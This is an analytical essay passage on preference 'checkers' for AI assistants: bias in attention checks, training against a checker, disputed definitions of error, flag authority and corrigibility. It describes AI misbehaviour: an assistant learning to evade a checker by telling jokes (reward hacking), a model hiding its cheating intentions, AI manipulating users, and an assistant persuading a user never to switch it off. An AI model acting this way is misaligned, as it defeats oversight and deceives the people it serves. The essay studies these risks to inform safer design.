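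Many of those flags may have been correct. If younger people are more often inattentive, even a perfect attention check will leave a sample that is too old. In other cases the check is flawed. YouGov found that removing a line break from an attention check helped people with small screens to pass it. Phone users are more likely to be young, less educated or on low incomes, so the line break had been making those groups seem less attentive than they were.

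Other evidence suggests that the problem is often modest. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* found that only age and race were consistently related to how people did on one kind of attention check, though not strongly, and that political variables had no consistent link. But Gallup warns that suspicious-looking answers are sometimes genuine and that strict removal rules may affect some groups more than others.

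Designers also need to look for bias against particular opinions, because comparing demographic groups may not reveal it, as with the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues filtered. A test report should give false-flag rates by answer as well as by demographic group. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* recommend reporting each group's accuracy, such as 98% for one and 87% for another, instead of a 95% average.

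The views of small groups are harder to recover. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, five answers per question were enough to recover, with 92% accuracy, the views of a group that made up 30% of annotators, but even 15 were not enough for a group that made up 10%. Designers may need to recruit more people from small groups, because collecting more answers from the same mix of people is an expensive way to learn those groups' views.

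### Training an AI against the checker

Test results can also become misleading after a developer starts using the checker. Suppose the developer trains an assistant to earn high ratings that the checker doesn't flag. Training then rewards the assistant both for serving people well and for influencing their ratings in ways the checker misses.

Suppose 180 of the 200 corrupted answers came from open flattery, and the checker catches 95% of those. The other 20 came from asking for a rating just after telling the user a joke, and the checker catches 45% of those. It therefore catches 171 of the first kind and 9 of the second, or 90% overall. The assistant then learns in training that flattery rarely works but jokes often do. If all 200 corrupted answers now come from jokes, the same checker catches only 90 of them, or 45%.

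This can happen even if the company only removes flagged ratings from the training data and doesn't penalise the assistant, because jokes that escape the checker still earn a reward. Williams and Carroll's booking chatbot showed a similar shift when it largely stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking. Optimising a model too hard for an imperfect learned reward can also make its real performance worse, according to research that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that too much training with a penalty for reasoning openly about cheating taught a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

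One defence is to keep a second checker out of training and use it only for occasional audits. This protection weakens if developers keep adjusting the assistant until it passes the audits, because that selects for an assistant that can fool the second checker too. Tests with induced values would need repeating after training, since the assistant may have learned new tricks that the earlier catch rate doesn't cover. Using evidence that the assistant can't alter, such as an airline's record of whether a booking exists, also gives it less to exploit.

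### Who decides what counts as an error

A checker can pass every test and still rely on a disputed definition of a mistake. Economists disagree about when a choice is a mistake, and annotators disagree about whether a post is hateful even when they highlight the same words in it. More accurate tests would not settle these disputes, because each side would score the same answers differently.

Stanford's slides give the example of an AI that learns to help researchers review papers. One reviewer writes 800 words and another writes 400. A designer might treat the shorter review as careless, but its author could be a junior researcher working 60-hour weeks and writing at midnight. If the designer's assumption leads the system to learn mainly from long reviews, it will be less useful to people like the second reviewer, who will then use it less and supply even less data.

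The way a question is asked can also cause the error that a checker detects. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who finds two options incomparable but has to pick one. She may pick differently each time, so a system that assumes she can always rank them will treat her as not fully rational. A checker that asks her twice would flag her answers as inconsistent. Letting her answer "I can't choose between these" would remove the apparent error and provide better evidence.

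Designers have to make such assumptions, but they can publish them. Stanford suggests recording who benefits and who loses from each technical choice. People affected by the checker should have some say in its rules. When two reasonable definitions of an error give different results, the checker could report both results. Someone with a single assistant could set some of the standards herself, such as whether a craving counts as a preference.

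Even then, she may reject the conclusion. In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong expects that if an AI tells someone "this is what you really prefer", the person will almost inevitably answer "no!" People tend to reject values imposed on them, even values they would otherwise not object to. A checker then has to classify the "no" as either evidence about her preferences or an unreliable reaction.

A customer's denial can be weak evidence about which dessert she prefers. In the public canteen example, the checker gave a probability of 0.79 that the customer preferred cake. Suppose the checker tells her that she prefers cake, and people in her position say "no" 95% of the time when the verdict is wrong and 80% of the time when it is right. Her "no" would lower the probability only from 0.79 to about 0.76. Asking her again in private, without announcing a verdict, would probably reveal more.

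Her "no" is much better evidence that she doesn't want the assistant to act on its verdict. That wish matters even if the verdict is correct, because people care about who makes their decisions as well as what they get. She would also have no way to correct a checker that flagged every objection as an error.

Armstrong suggests involving people in building the account of their preferences, so that they are more willing to accept it. He also raises the possibility of an AI subtly manipulating people towards that account if its designers were confident it was safe. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. A person's agreement would also no longer test whether the account was right, because it would show only that the manipulation had worked.

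### How much authority a flag should carry

Designers can give a checker different amounts of authority. The table shows how each amount would affect the 490 sound answers that the checker flags by mistake in the base-rate example.

| What the checker may do | Effect of the 490 false flags |
|---|---|
| Report only | The answers keep their full weight, but carry a mistaken warning |
| Ask again | 490 people answer an unnecessary question |
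| Discount | 490 sound answers lose some or all of their influence |
| Act against a stated wish | 490 people get something they asked not to have |

When a participant in its general population survey failed an attention check, *The Base Rate Study* reviewed the person's speed, pattern of answers and other checks before deciding whether to reject the submission. It rejected 42 submissions and ended up with 2,108 participants. An assistant could similarly treat a flag as a reason to look further, and discount evidence only when the follow-up supports the flag.

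There is a strong case that a flag alone should never justify acting against a stated wish. Even a correct flag shows only that the evidence is unreliable, not that the person wants the opposite. Most flags are wrong when corruption is rare, and asking the person again is easier than undoing a purchase or a medical decision.

A checker could also make an AI less willing to let people stop it. Benavoli and colleagues discuss a game in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action that a person can block. Suppose the action is worth 10 if the person wants it and −10 if she doesn't. The table shows the robot's expected value from acting at once and from asking first.

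| Robot's confidence that she wants the action | Act at once | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

The robot acts without asking only when it is very confident and also considers the person unreliable. A checker that flags her objections encourages both beliefs. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in their model, a robot always remains under supervision if the person is fully rational. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has to represent its own uncertainty about her preferences to remain under supervision, though this may not be enough.

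*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a related worry that an AI that has learned all it can about people's preferences might see no further reason to defer, even if its best guess were badly wrong. To make shutdown reliable, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction priority over any amount of success at the task. Designers could give a stated refusal similar priority, so that no flag could outweigh it.

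Stanford's slides allow more intervention. A system could override preferences that seriously harm others, that people formed in poor conditions such as fatigue or manipulation, or that add up to a collective problem, but it would have to explain the override and let people appeal. Harm to others can justify refusing a request whether or not the request is reliable evidence of what someone wants. Overriding preferences because of fatigue or manipulation is riskier here, because a checker is meant to detect those conditions, and its false flags could become grounds for overruling people.

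An assistant that never acts against a user's stated wishes will sometimes respect a wish that someone else has manipulated. It could still warn the user, suggest waiting, or decline to carry out the request. The user might also authorise a specific restriction in advance, such as a spending limit, and say how she can remove it. The assistant would then be following her own instruction and wouldn't have to decide which of her wishes is the real one.

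### Does a correctable AI need a theory of preferences?

Some researchers would prioritize making AI correctable, without relying on a full theory of human values. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, describes an AI that helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He argues that such an AI doesn't need a very accurate model of its user. It only has to predict, for instance, that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button and doesn't want it to lie to her.

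Christiano expects a sufficiently correctable AI to become more correctable, because even an AI with a rough idea of its user's preferences would know that she wants that idea to improve. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps don't matter much. But an AI that infers her values from a slightly wrong model may end up working against her. This risk is a serious objection to a powerful checker, because any written theory of preference will be wrong somewhere.

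Armstrong disagrees that designers can leave values out. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, he imagines a "low-impact" AI that can turn on a yellow light or start a nuclear war. Nearly everyone would say the light has the smaller impact, but an AI could have a standard by which the light is an unthinkable disaster and the war is minor. To exclude that standard, designers have to specify which changes matter to people. Armstrong thinks the same applies to correctability, because designers must specify which actions leave people in control.

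Armstrong added that this is strictly easier than writing a full theory of values, since people who disagree about morality agree much more about what a low-impact or correctable AI should do. A commenter replied that informal reasoning might give enough confidence, unless Armstrong wanted near certainty, and that a capable AI would probably not adopt such a strange standard for lights. Armstrong answered that calling some standards unreasonable requires at least a partial definition of a reasonable one.

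Christiano's and Armstrong's positions are closer than they seem. Christiano's AI has to recognise when it is misleading someone, which he considers fairly easy to predict from a description of the proposed action. Armstrong would count that as part of a simplified theory of preferences. For a checker, such a theory might cover whether a user knows what the AI did, can refuse, and can undo the result, while leaving matters of taste to the user.

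It is uncertain how well correctability would work in practice. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that, in the original version of the idea, correctability does not reinforce itself and only gives engineers more chances to improve the AI's other properties. Max Harms has proposed making correctability an AI's only goal, but he told Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that essentially nobody had tested this empirically.

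Correctability would also still depend on human evidence. An assistant could let its user turn it off at any time but spend months persuading her that she never needs to. Her decision to leave it running would then be poor evidence that she was satisfied, and a checker would have to examine that decision as carefully as her ratings.
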